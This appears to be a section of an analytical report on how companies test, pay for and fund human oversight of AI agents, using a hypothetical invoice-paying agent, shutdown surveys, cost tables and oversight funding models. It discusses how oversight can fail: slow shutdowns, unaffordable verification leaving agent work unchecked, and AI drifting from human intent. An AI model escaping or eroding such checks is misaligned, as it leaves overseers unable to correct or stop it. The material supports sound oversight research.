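| Slowest of ten unannounced stops | 49 minutes | At most 16 | At most 10 | Above 16 | Above 60 |
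| Drills with a payment after the stop | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 59 | Any | Any that staff can't explain |
| Urgent invoices paid by hand in a day | 250 | At least 240 | At least 285 | Below 240 | Not on this ground alone |

The company can collect these results beforehand in a trial where the agent prepares payments and clerks release every one. It could expand the agent's authority by letting it work at night or by raising the amount above which a clerk must review a payment. Lowering the spending cap or reducing the number of suppliers would narrow that authority.

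The thresholds for planted errors allow for chance. If clerks catch 44 of 60, the lower end of the confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 61%, and if they catch 52, it is about 76%. Clerks who truly catch 80% of errors would still score below 44 in about one test in 13, leading the company to narrow the agent's authority needlessly, and would reach 52 by luck in about one test in eight. A needless month-long restriction usually costs less than a mistaken expansion, so the company could narrow the agent's authority after one bad test but expand it only after two good ones in a row.

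The company should act on the worst row instead of averaging them, because catching more errors doesn't make up for a stop that takes 49 minutes. The agent meets every condition for starting except stop time, and none of the conditions for expanding, so the company should reduce its authority until it can stop the agent faster. Keeping the loss within €100,000 over 49 minutes would limit the agent to about €2,000 a minute, or 80 payments an hour instead of 250. The better remedy is to let any clerk stop the agent, which would have removed the 40 minutes spent waiting for the owner. The company should then repeat the drills before restoring the agent's normal speed.

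The usual order does not apply when the manual fallback fails its test, because suspending the agent would force the company to rely on that fallback. The company should instead move work back to the clerks gradually while they practise.

### What companies say about their own readiness

Surveys suggest that few companies could fill in such a scorecard. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 of them worldwide (*AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape*, 2026). When asked how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% didn't know, 32% believed it could do so within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. Only 12% reported that their organisation has a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI, according to a later ISACA release.

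These answers come from individuals, so the 56% who don't know can't be read as the share of companies that can't stop their AI. An auditor may not know something that a colleague in operations does. The 32% are reporting a belief that many of them have probably never tested. The question also concerns AI systems in general, many of which only answer questions and are easier to stop than an agent that pays invoices.

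In Europe, ISACA found that 59% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt a system, and 21% thought they could do it within half an hour. SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026) puts the European sample at 681. The 21% doesn't show that Europe is slower than the worldwide figure of 32%, which is for halting a system within an hour.

ISACA is a certification body (Infosecurity Magazine, *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack*), so it has some interest in the result, since worried employers may want more certified staff. Companies that sell security software have a more direct interest. Kiteworks, which sells software for exchanging data securely, surveyed 225 security, IT and risk leaders for its *2026 Data Security Forecast Findings*, which reports that 60% could not terminate a misbehaving agent quickly.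 In a later survey, only 21% had deployed a kill switch, and Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* concludes that the gap widened from 60% to 79%.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the difference of 19 points could come from the wording of the questions, though chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Kiteworks' *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys* gives the later sample as 459 organisations and describes the 21% as those that can *automatically* terminate an agent's access. A company whose clerk can stop an agent by hand in one minute could therefore count as able to stop it in the earlier survey but not in the later one. The later survey also found that 23% of organisations running AI in production had never tested their termination process end to end. Up to 77% may therefore have tested it at least once, which is far higher than ISACA's 12% and hard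 to reconcile with the 21%.

Other surveys have similar problems:

- A press release carried by AAP, an Australian news agency, and tied to a conference held by the data-recovery company Rubrik says that only 30% of organisations have robust, tested ways to reverse an agent's harmful actions. Respondents had to judge what counts as robust.
- The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, reports that 47% of respondents had a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and that detection and response took hours or even days.
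- Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, of 418 IT and security professionals, put the share with incidents at nearly two-thirds, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Token Security, a vendor, commissioned it.

Vendors can still influence research when a non-profit publishes it. Another vendor, Zenity, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). Even if nobody falsifies anything, a sponsor can affect the questions, how an incident is defined and which results are publicised.

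Vendors' surveys are reasonable evidence that a problem exists in many companies, especially when several vendors with different products find it, but they don't reliably measure how common it is or whether it is growing. Findings that don't help the sponsor, such as Kiteworks' figure on testing, deserve somewhat more trust.

### Comparing companies and countries

Official statistics don't show what share of companies with AI agents are able to stop them. Gondauri and Batiashvili cite Eurostat's figure that 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, and an almost identical OECD figure for companies in countries with data. Both figures count companies that use AI for any purpose, which Gondauri and Batiashvili distinguish from building AI into regular work and from delegating actions to it. They also note that global public datasets don't yet measure the capacity to override AI.

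International comparisons of AI policy mostly examine documents. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores countries from 1 to 5 on override and deactivation. A policy that never mentions them gets 1, and one that clearly defines accessible mechanisms for all relevant scenarios gets 5. A country could get a 5 even if none of its companies had ever practised stopping an agent. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes an indicator for human authorisation of agents' high-risk operations, based on published guidance on agents. Some of its other indicators come closer to measuring practice, such as whether authorities verified corrections after an incident, but these rely on official notices and may favour countries that publish more.

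A statistical office could learn more by asking companies for facts instead of opinions. It could ask when they last stopped a working agent without warning the staff, how many minutes passed before the agent's last action took effect, and whose records show this. It could also ask how many errors they planted to test their reviewers and how many the reviewers caught. The office would need to sample companies at random, count those that don't know the answers, and ask separately about agents that can act without approval.

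Even then, the raw numbers wouldn't be comparable. The invoice agent sends 50 payments in 12 minutes, while Knight's software made about a million trades in the same time. A better measure is the loss an agent could cause before it stops, relative to what its owner can bear. Catch rates are also hard to compare, because a company can improve its score by planting obvious errors. If an outside auditor supplied the same set of false invoices to every company in an industry, a score of 80% would mean roughly the same thing at each. The auditor would have to keep changing the set, since the invoices would soon circulate among the companies.

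## Paying for oversight

At the invoice company, nine clerks working eight hours at €48 an hour cost €3,456 a day. Their 600 reviews prevent about €9,600 of expected losses.

### The invoice company's account

Five minutes of a clerk's work costs €4, but the company also pays her for the time between reviews. Dividing the €3,456 staffing cost by 600 reviews gives €5.76 per review, which raises the threshold for review from €1,000 to €1,440. If the €48 hourly rate doesn't already cover the two extra clerks who fill in for absences, a review costs €7.04 and the threshold is €1,760.

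The higher figures are appropriate for deciding how many clerks to hire. Once the clerks are employed, an extra review in a quiet hour costs almost nothing, so raising the threshold saves money only if the company then employs fewer people.

Reviewers are the largest cost but not the only one. The other figures here are rough assumptions for a year of 250 working days:

| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
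| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers | Nine clerks at their desks | €864,000 |
| Needless delays | 18 correct payments held each day, at €50 each | €225,000 |
| Seeded tests | 60 planted errors a month, about 35 hours of work | €20,000 |
| Fallback practice | Two hours a week for each clerk, and four half-day drills | €50,000 |
| Logs and stop controls | Software and its upkeep | €60,000 |
| Total | | €1,219,000 |

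The reviews prevent about €2.4 million of losses a year, which gives the company a net gain of roughly €1.2 million. Delay costs more than testing, practice and software combined. If clerks wrongly held 2% of correct payments instead of 3%, the company would save €75,000 a year.

The last two items cost €110,000 a year and save money only when something goes badly wrong. If they let the company stop a fault in 12 minutes instead of 49, they would save about €231,000 per fault, assuming nobody returns the money. One such fault every two years would then justify the expense. If suppliers returned 80% of the money, it would take two or three such faults a year. Spending on stop controls is therefore justified mainly by faults where the money can't be recovered, such as payments to a fraudster.

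### Published estimates

The best-known estimate of the cost of human oversight is a forecast made before the EU's AI Act existed. The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, estimated that oversight would cost €7,764 a year per AI product. Of this, €6,400 pays for a tenth of a data scientist's time, €500 for software, and €864 for 27 hours of hiring, software upgrades and training.

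That sum would pay the invoice company's clerks for a little over two days. A tenth of a working day is 48 minutes, enough for nine or ten reviews, and the company needs 600. CEPS and its partners were estimating the cost for an average product, and they acknowledged three large unknowns: how many existing systems lacked oversight, what kind regulators would accept, and whether systems would need a redesign. The figure may be reasonable for a system that someone monitors occasionally, but it is far too low for an agent whose actions wait for a person's approval.

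Together, the five proposed requirements would cost €29,277 a year, about 17% of the value of a €170,000 reference system. Allowing for work that companies already did, the researchers expected the cost to fall to €18,629 by 2025.

CEPS (2021) responded to a paper by the Center for Data Innovation that had led newspapers to report that the Act would cost Europe's economy $36 billion. The study's own high projections for 2021 to 2025 do add up to about €31 billion, or roughly $36 billion at its exchange rate. But they multiply €29,277 by the number of AI systems in the EU, with no allowance for existing practice, while the Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems.

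Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, add that the European Commission left some of the study's cost categories out of its own assessment, so the two documents need separate treatment. According to the UK Government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, the study counted only compliance costs and left out effects on small firms, prices and consumers' trust. The study therefore can't show whether oversight is worth its cost.

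To answer that, companies would need to know what errors cost. Gondauri and Batiashvili note that comparable worldwide data on the cost of model errors don't yet exist. For now, a deployer's own trial is probably a better guide than any published average.

### Why companies may spend too little

The invoice company has good reason to pay for reviews because it bears the loss when a payment goes wrong. Suppose instead that three-quarters of each loss fell on suppliers, say because the agent underpaid them and they rarely noticed. The company would then save only a quarter as much by catching an error, so its threshold for review would rise from €1,440 to €5,760. It would save money by no longer reviewing payments between those amounts, while suppliers would bear most of the losses from the errors it missed.

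Rare losses are also hard to see in a budget. If a serious fault has a 10% chance of occurring in any year, a manager who holds the job for three years has a 73% chance of never seeing one, but she sees the cost of oversight every month. After two years without a fault, she may conclude that the company is overspending, although two such years are likely whether or not it is.

Spare capacity is an obvious place to save money. Cutting the clerks from nine to seven saves €192,000 a year and adds only about four minutes to the average wait on a normal day. But after a surge, seven clerks need most of a working day to clear the backlog, and the manager who made the cut may no longer be running the department when that happens.

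### Checking as the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this problem will grow across the whole economy. In their model, automating a task keeps getting cheaper, while verifying the result depends on human time. They compare two costs for each task:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here i is how hard the task is to automate, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is computing power combined with the knowledge available to AI systems, w is the wage, t is how long it takes to find out whether the result was right, and S is people's stock of experience. Firms automate a task when automating it costs less than w. They can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than a budget B.

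Some tasks are cheap to automate and to check, such as matching an invoice to an order. Others are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, such as corporate strategy, where it may take years to learn whether the advice was good. Catalini and colleagues call the second group the "Runaway Risk Zone", because firms gain from using agents for these tasks without supervision.

Suppose firms can automate 40% of all tasks and people can afford to check 50%. Assume that people can check everything firms have automated so far, since early uses of AI, such as chat and short code, tended to produce output that people could judge in seconds. If K doubles while wages stay the same, firms can automate 80% of tasks. People can still afford to check only 50%, so 30% of all tasks are now automated but too expensive to check.

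Experience then starts to shrink. In the simplified model it changes according to

change in S = T₁ + T₂ − d × S

where T₁ is time spent doing the work, T₂ is time spent practising in simulations, and d is the rate at which people lose experience. In the long run S settles at (T₁ + T₂) / d. If agents take over half of the hands-on work and nobody adds practice, S eventually halves and the cost of every check doubles. At the invoice company, a review would cost €11.52 and the threshold would be €2,880. This happens slowly. If people lose 20% of their experience a year, S has fallen by only 23% after three years, so the saving on training shows up long before the damage.

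The two trends also reinforce each other. When experts check an agent's work, their corrections become training data that helps automate the next task. Each expert still has reason to sell her corrections, because a competitor will supply them if she refuses.

Firms may respond by having AI check AI. In Catalini and colleagues' model, this makes verification look cheap, but the checker may miss the same errors as the agent, so more errors go undetected. They represent this with a penalty they assume is much larger than 1.

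Firms free-ride on each other's oversight work. A firm that develops better checks pays the whole cost, but other firms can use the resulting tools and knowledge. If it also bears only part of the damage its own agents cause, it will invest less in checks than would be best for society. Buyers who can't tell checked work from unchecked work will choose the cheaper supplier, so careful firms may lose business.

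#### What would weaken the argument

The model is theoretical, and its conclusions depend on assumptions that could be wrong.

Catalini and colleagues treat the cost of a check as proportional to the time before the truth emerges, arguing that a verifier is responsible for the result throughout that period. But an invoice clerk can compare a bill with the order in five minutes, without waiting a month to see whether the supplier complains. Good records can let people check work before its outcome is known, and the paper recommends tamper-evident logs for this purpose. Some results, such as mathematical proofs, are also much easier to check than to produce. If agents' work increasingly comes with evidence that is easy to check, the cost of verification could fall quickly.

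The simplified model also assumes that people gain experience by doing or practising the work, but not by checking it. Earlier evidence about skill decay gives this some support, but clerks surely learn something from catching a forged invoice. The more they learn from checking, the less serious the decline.

In the paper, experience can either lower or raise the cost of checking. With a fixed wage, more experienced people check more cheaply, so training solves part of the problem. But in an extension, experts' wages rise faster than their speed. If an expert has four times the experience, works four times as fast and earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much. Training more experts would then shrink the set of tasks that firms can afford to check, unless the larger supply of experts lowered their wages. The policy advice depends on which effect is stronger, and the model doesn't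 show which one is.

The measure of danger is also crude. It is the share of tasks that agents can do minus the share that people can check. If agents can do half of all tasks and people can check only the other half, the difference is zero, and the model predicts no drift away from what people want, even though nobody is checking the agents' work. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the unchecked automated tasks are what matter, but their equation for drift uses the simpler difference.

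The penalty for AI checking AI is an assumption. In Anthropic's experiment, a second model stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Shared blind spots are a real risk, but an imperfect automated check may still do better than a tired person.

These objections weaken the prediction that supervision must become unaffordable. They do much less damage to the narrower argument that firms underinvest when others bear the losses, which doesn't require computing power to grow at all. One practical rule from the paper also survives them. It would limit the amount of agent work so that

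agent work × share that nobody verifies × degree of misalignment ≤ an acceptable loss

With the same degree of misalignment, a firm that raises the verified share from 60% to 80% could run twice as much agent work. Spending on oversight therefore lets a firm automate more.

### Who could pay

Money for oversight can come from several places, and each arrangement changes what the overseer has reason to do.

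| Source | Who pays | Who controls the overseer | Likely incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployer's budget | The company using the agent | The company's managers | Catch errors that cost the company money |
| Liability and insurance | The company, through damages or premiums | Courts and insurers | Prevent losses that victims can prove |
| Mandatory audits | Usually the audited company | The auditor, under rules set by the state | Pass the audit, and keep the client |
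| Developers' fees | Large AI developers | A public office | Supervise developers without using tax money |
| Industry levy | All firms in a sector | A public supervisor | Keep the sector stable, perhaps too gently |
| General taxation | The public | Government and legislature | Serve the public, while money and interest last |

These sources complement each other. A levy can fund an inspector, but it won't put a clerk in front of the invoice agent.

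#### Liability and insurance

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm to others. In Catalini and colleagues' model, it raises how much firms are willing to spend on verification. Liability works less well when victims don't know which agent harmed them, or when the company couldn't pay. A company with €5 million in assets whose agent could do €50 million of damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount.

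Insurance can help by turning a rare loss into a regular bill. Suppose the invoice company expects one serious fault every ten years. With a 49-minute stop the expected loss is about €30,600 a year, and with a 12-minute stop it is €7,500. If an insurer adds 40% for its costs and profit, the premiums are about €43,000 and €10,500. The manager who doubted the value of stop drills would then see a saving of about €32,000 a year, provided the insurer checks the drills and adjusts its price. The policy should still leave part of each loss with the company, or the company will have less reason to be careful.

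Insurers can also decline to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wordings that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A company may therefore learn only after a fault that it isn't covered. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers insurance for agents together with audits against its own standard. Insurers that pay claims have good reason to want strict audits, but a new insurer may be tempted to make them easier to pass in order to attract its first customers.

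Catalini and colleagues expect software companies to compete by selling guaranteed results instead of agents. They also warn that only a few firms may have enough money to guarantee results, and that these firms could hire most of the best experts. Small companies would then have to choose between expensive insured agents and cheap ones that nobody has checked properly.

#### Mandatory audits

Illinois' SB 315 requires large AI developers to undergo independent safety compliance audits from the start of 2027, in addition to its other duties, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

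Two California bills from 2025 addressed who would audit AI. SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private standards bodies certify AI developers and giving certified developers some legal protection. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. Legal protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

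The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* forecast that outside checks would cost €3,000 to €7,500 per application for verifying compliance, and €1,000 to €2,000 a day for auditing a company's quality-management system. At the upper daily rate, a ten-day audit would cost €20,000, which is less than the invoice company spends on its clerks in six days. The company would still need the clerks, since an auditor can examine whether they catch planted errors but can't do their work.

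#### Fees and levies

New York's RAISE Act makes large AI developers pay for their own supervision. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Financial Services will charge each of them a share of all the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. A large developer that hasn't paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model (one of the most powerful models) in the state.

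The section requires "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify what they should be proportional to. Suppose supervision costs $5 million and is paid for by two developers with annual revenues of $50 billion and $500 million. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $2.5 million. If they split it by revenue, the larger would pay about $4.95 million and the smaller about $50,000. The choice matters less as long as only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to pay.

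Banks and insurers already fund the same department through similar charges. This works better than an ordinary consultancy fee because the developer can't choose a different supervisor or refuse to renew the contract. The department still has to resist pressure from the few companies that fund it, particularly if one threatens to leave the state.

The EU's Digital Services Act uses a comparable levy: the largest online platforms and search engines pay the European Commission up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income for supervising them. A limit based on profit would work badly for AI, because a developer that loses money while it expands would owe nothing. A levy on revenue or computing power would avoid this problem, but it would also charge struggling companies.

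These fees mostly pay for supervising model developers. A legislature that wanted to support deployers could spend part of a levy on shared tests and training. Otherwise, the invoice company would still have to pay for its own clerks.

### Public budgets and staff

Governments initially gave their AI oversight bodies very different resources. In 2023, Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. In 2024, the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The European Commission announced in May 2024 that its AI Office would employ more than 140 people. These are early figures, and current budgets may be quite different.

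Staffing plans can go out of date quickly, as happened with the AI Office. The Commission's impact assessment had forecast five full-time posts at EU level and between one and 25 in each member state, or 27 to 675 across the 27 countries. The later plan for the AI Office was much larger than the EU-level forecast, partly because the final Act also covers general-purpose models, which the original proposal did not.

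WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September 2026 that New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) had made its first full-time appointment and was due to add more staff in the following weeks and months. Employees elsewhere in the department were already working on the law, the RAISE Act. DIGIT will receive reports of serious incidents within 72 hours and summaries of developers' internal risk assessments every three months. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that DIGIT may write further rules and must publish a yearly report from January 2028.

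Counting only DIGIT's staff would understate what the state can do, because other public money also supports this work. The Paypers reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety plans, has $55 million in donations and capital. The state's Attorney General announced a separate AI enforcement unit in November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

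The amount of expertise a budget buys also varies from place to place. With $10 million, an agency can employ 50 people who cost $200,000 each or 20 who cost $500,000, and it may need the more expensive staff to test the newest models. Oversight bodies also do different jobs. A research institute can be excellent at finding dangerous behaviour but have no power to order a company to fix it, and a regulator with that power may have no staff who can run the tests.

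A more useful comparison would give each body a known incident and measure how long it takes to find the cause and get a correction. A large budget makes a good result more likely. An office with one specialist can't cover nights and holidays or handle two incidents at once, whatever its legal powers.

### When the supervised company pays

Auditors have trouble staying independent when a client can replace them. Suppose an auditor earns €100,000 a year from a company and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If the company replaced her over a critical report, she would lose €500,000. If she hid a fault and there was a 10% chance that somebody would discover it later, the penalty would have to exceed €5 million to make reporting it the better financial choice.

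Most auditors have professional standards, but they also have financial motives, and an honest report can lose them money. The state can change this without paying for the audit itself. A public body could assign the auditor for a fixed term and collect the fee from the company. The company couldn't choose, dismiss or reward the auditor, so she would lose nothing by writing an honest report.

The same reasoning applies to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to having them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Working inside the company lets an evaluator see failed tests, question the engineers and notice problems before a model reaches customers. An auditor who visits once a year sees mainly what the company has prepared.

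But a company that invites evaluators can usually withdraw the invitation, and it may also control their access and what they can publish. Evaluators who work alongside the engineers every day may come to share the engineers' view of acceptable risk, even if no one pressures them.

Banking has a stronger version of this arrangement, in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US regulator, keeps examiners permanently at the largest national banks. The banks fund the regulator through compulsory charges, but the examiners work for the regulator, and a bank can't make them leave. Embedded evaluators would come closer to this if an outside body hired and paid them, the company couldn't end the arrangement early, and they could report serious problems to a regulator without the company's permission.

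If a company can release a model despite an evaluator's objection, keep the objection secret and decline to renew her contract, she is in practice an adviser. Her work may still be useful, but it doesn't prove to customers that someone independent approved the model.

Embedded evaluators would also see only part of the problem. They might find that a model repeats payments under certain conditions, but they couldn't know whether the invoice company has anyone on duty who would notice.

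### Sharing the cost

Oversight is harder for small companies to afford because some of its costs don't shrink with the business. For a company with a twentieth of the invoice company's payments, reviews would prevent €120,000 of losses a year and cost about €43,000, plus €11,000 in delays. The remaining €66,000 or so wouldn't cover the same €80,000 that the larger company spends on seeded tests, logs and stop controls. If four such companies shared those fixed costs, each would pay €20,000 and gain about €46,000 overall.

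Small companies could also share reviewers. If nine companies each had one clerk who was busy 70% of the time, the average wait for a review would be about 12 minutes. If they pooled the work, eight clerks could handle it with an average wait of 1.2 minutes. But the clerks would know each company's suppliers less well, and the companies would have to protect their records from each other. Pooling also helps little if all nine companies use the same agent and receive a faulty update on the same morning.

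Pooling data may be even more valuable. The invoice company alone would need 120 working days to collect enough error-free payments to justify letting its agent send €400,000 without review. Ten similar companies using the same version of the agent could collect as many in 12 days, provided their invoices were enough alike for one company's experience to apply to the others.

Poorer countries could divide the work in a similar way. Keeping one specialist on duty at all times takes about five people, since there are 168 hours in a week and staff take leave. Ten countries with three specialists each can't do this separately, but together they could keep six people on duty around the clock. They could also test a widely used model once and publish the results for everyone.

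Catalini and colleagues favour treating verification tools and reliable test data as public goods, partly because more users can benefit at little extra cost. They also argue that openly available models let independent researchers check safety claims instead of relying on the developer's word. This could help countries that a large developer has little commercial reason to assist. But running the tests requires skilled people and computing power, and anyone can download an open model and misuse it.

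Some oversight has to be done locally. A shared laboratory may never have worked with a country's tax forms, languages or payment systems, so local staff need to test the agent on those. A regional centre can warn a small bank that its agent is faulty, but someone at the bank must still be able to block the agent's payments and serve customers by hand.
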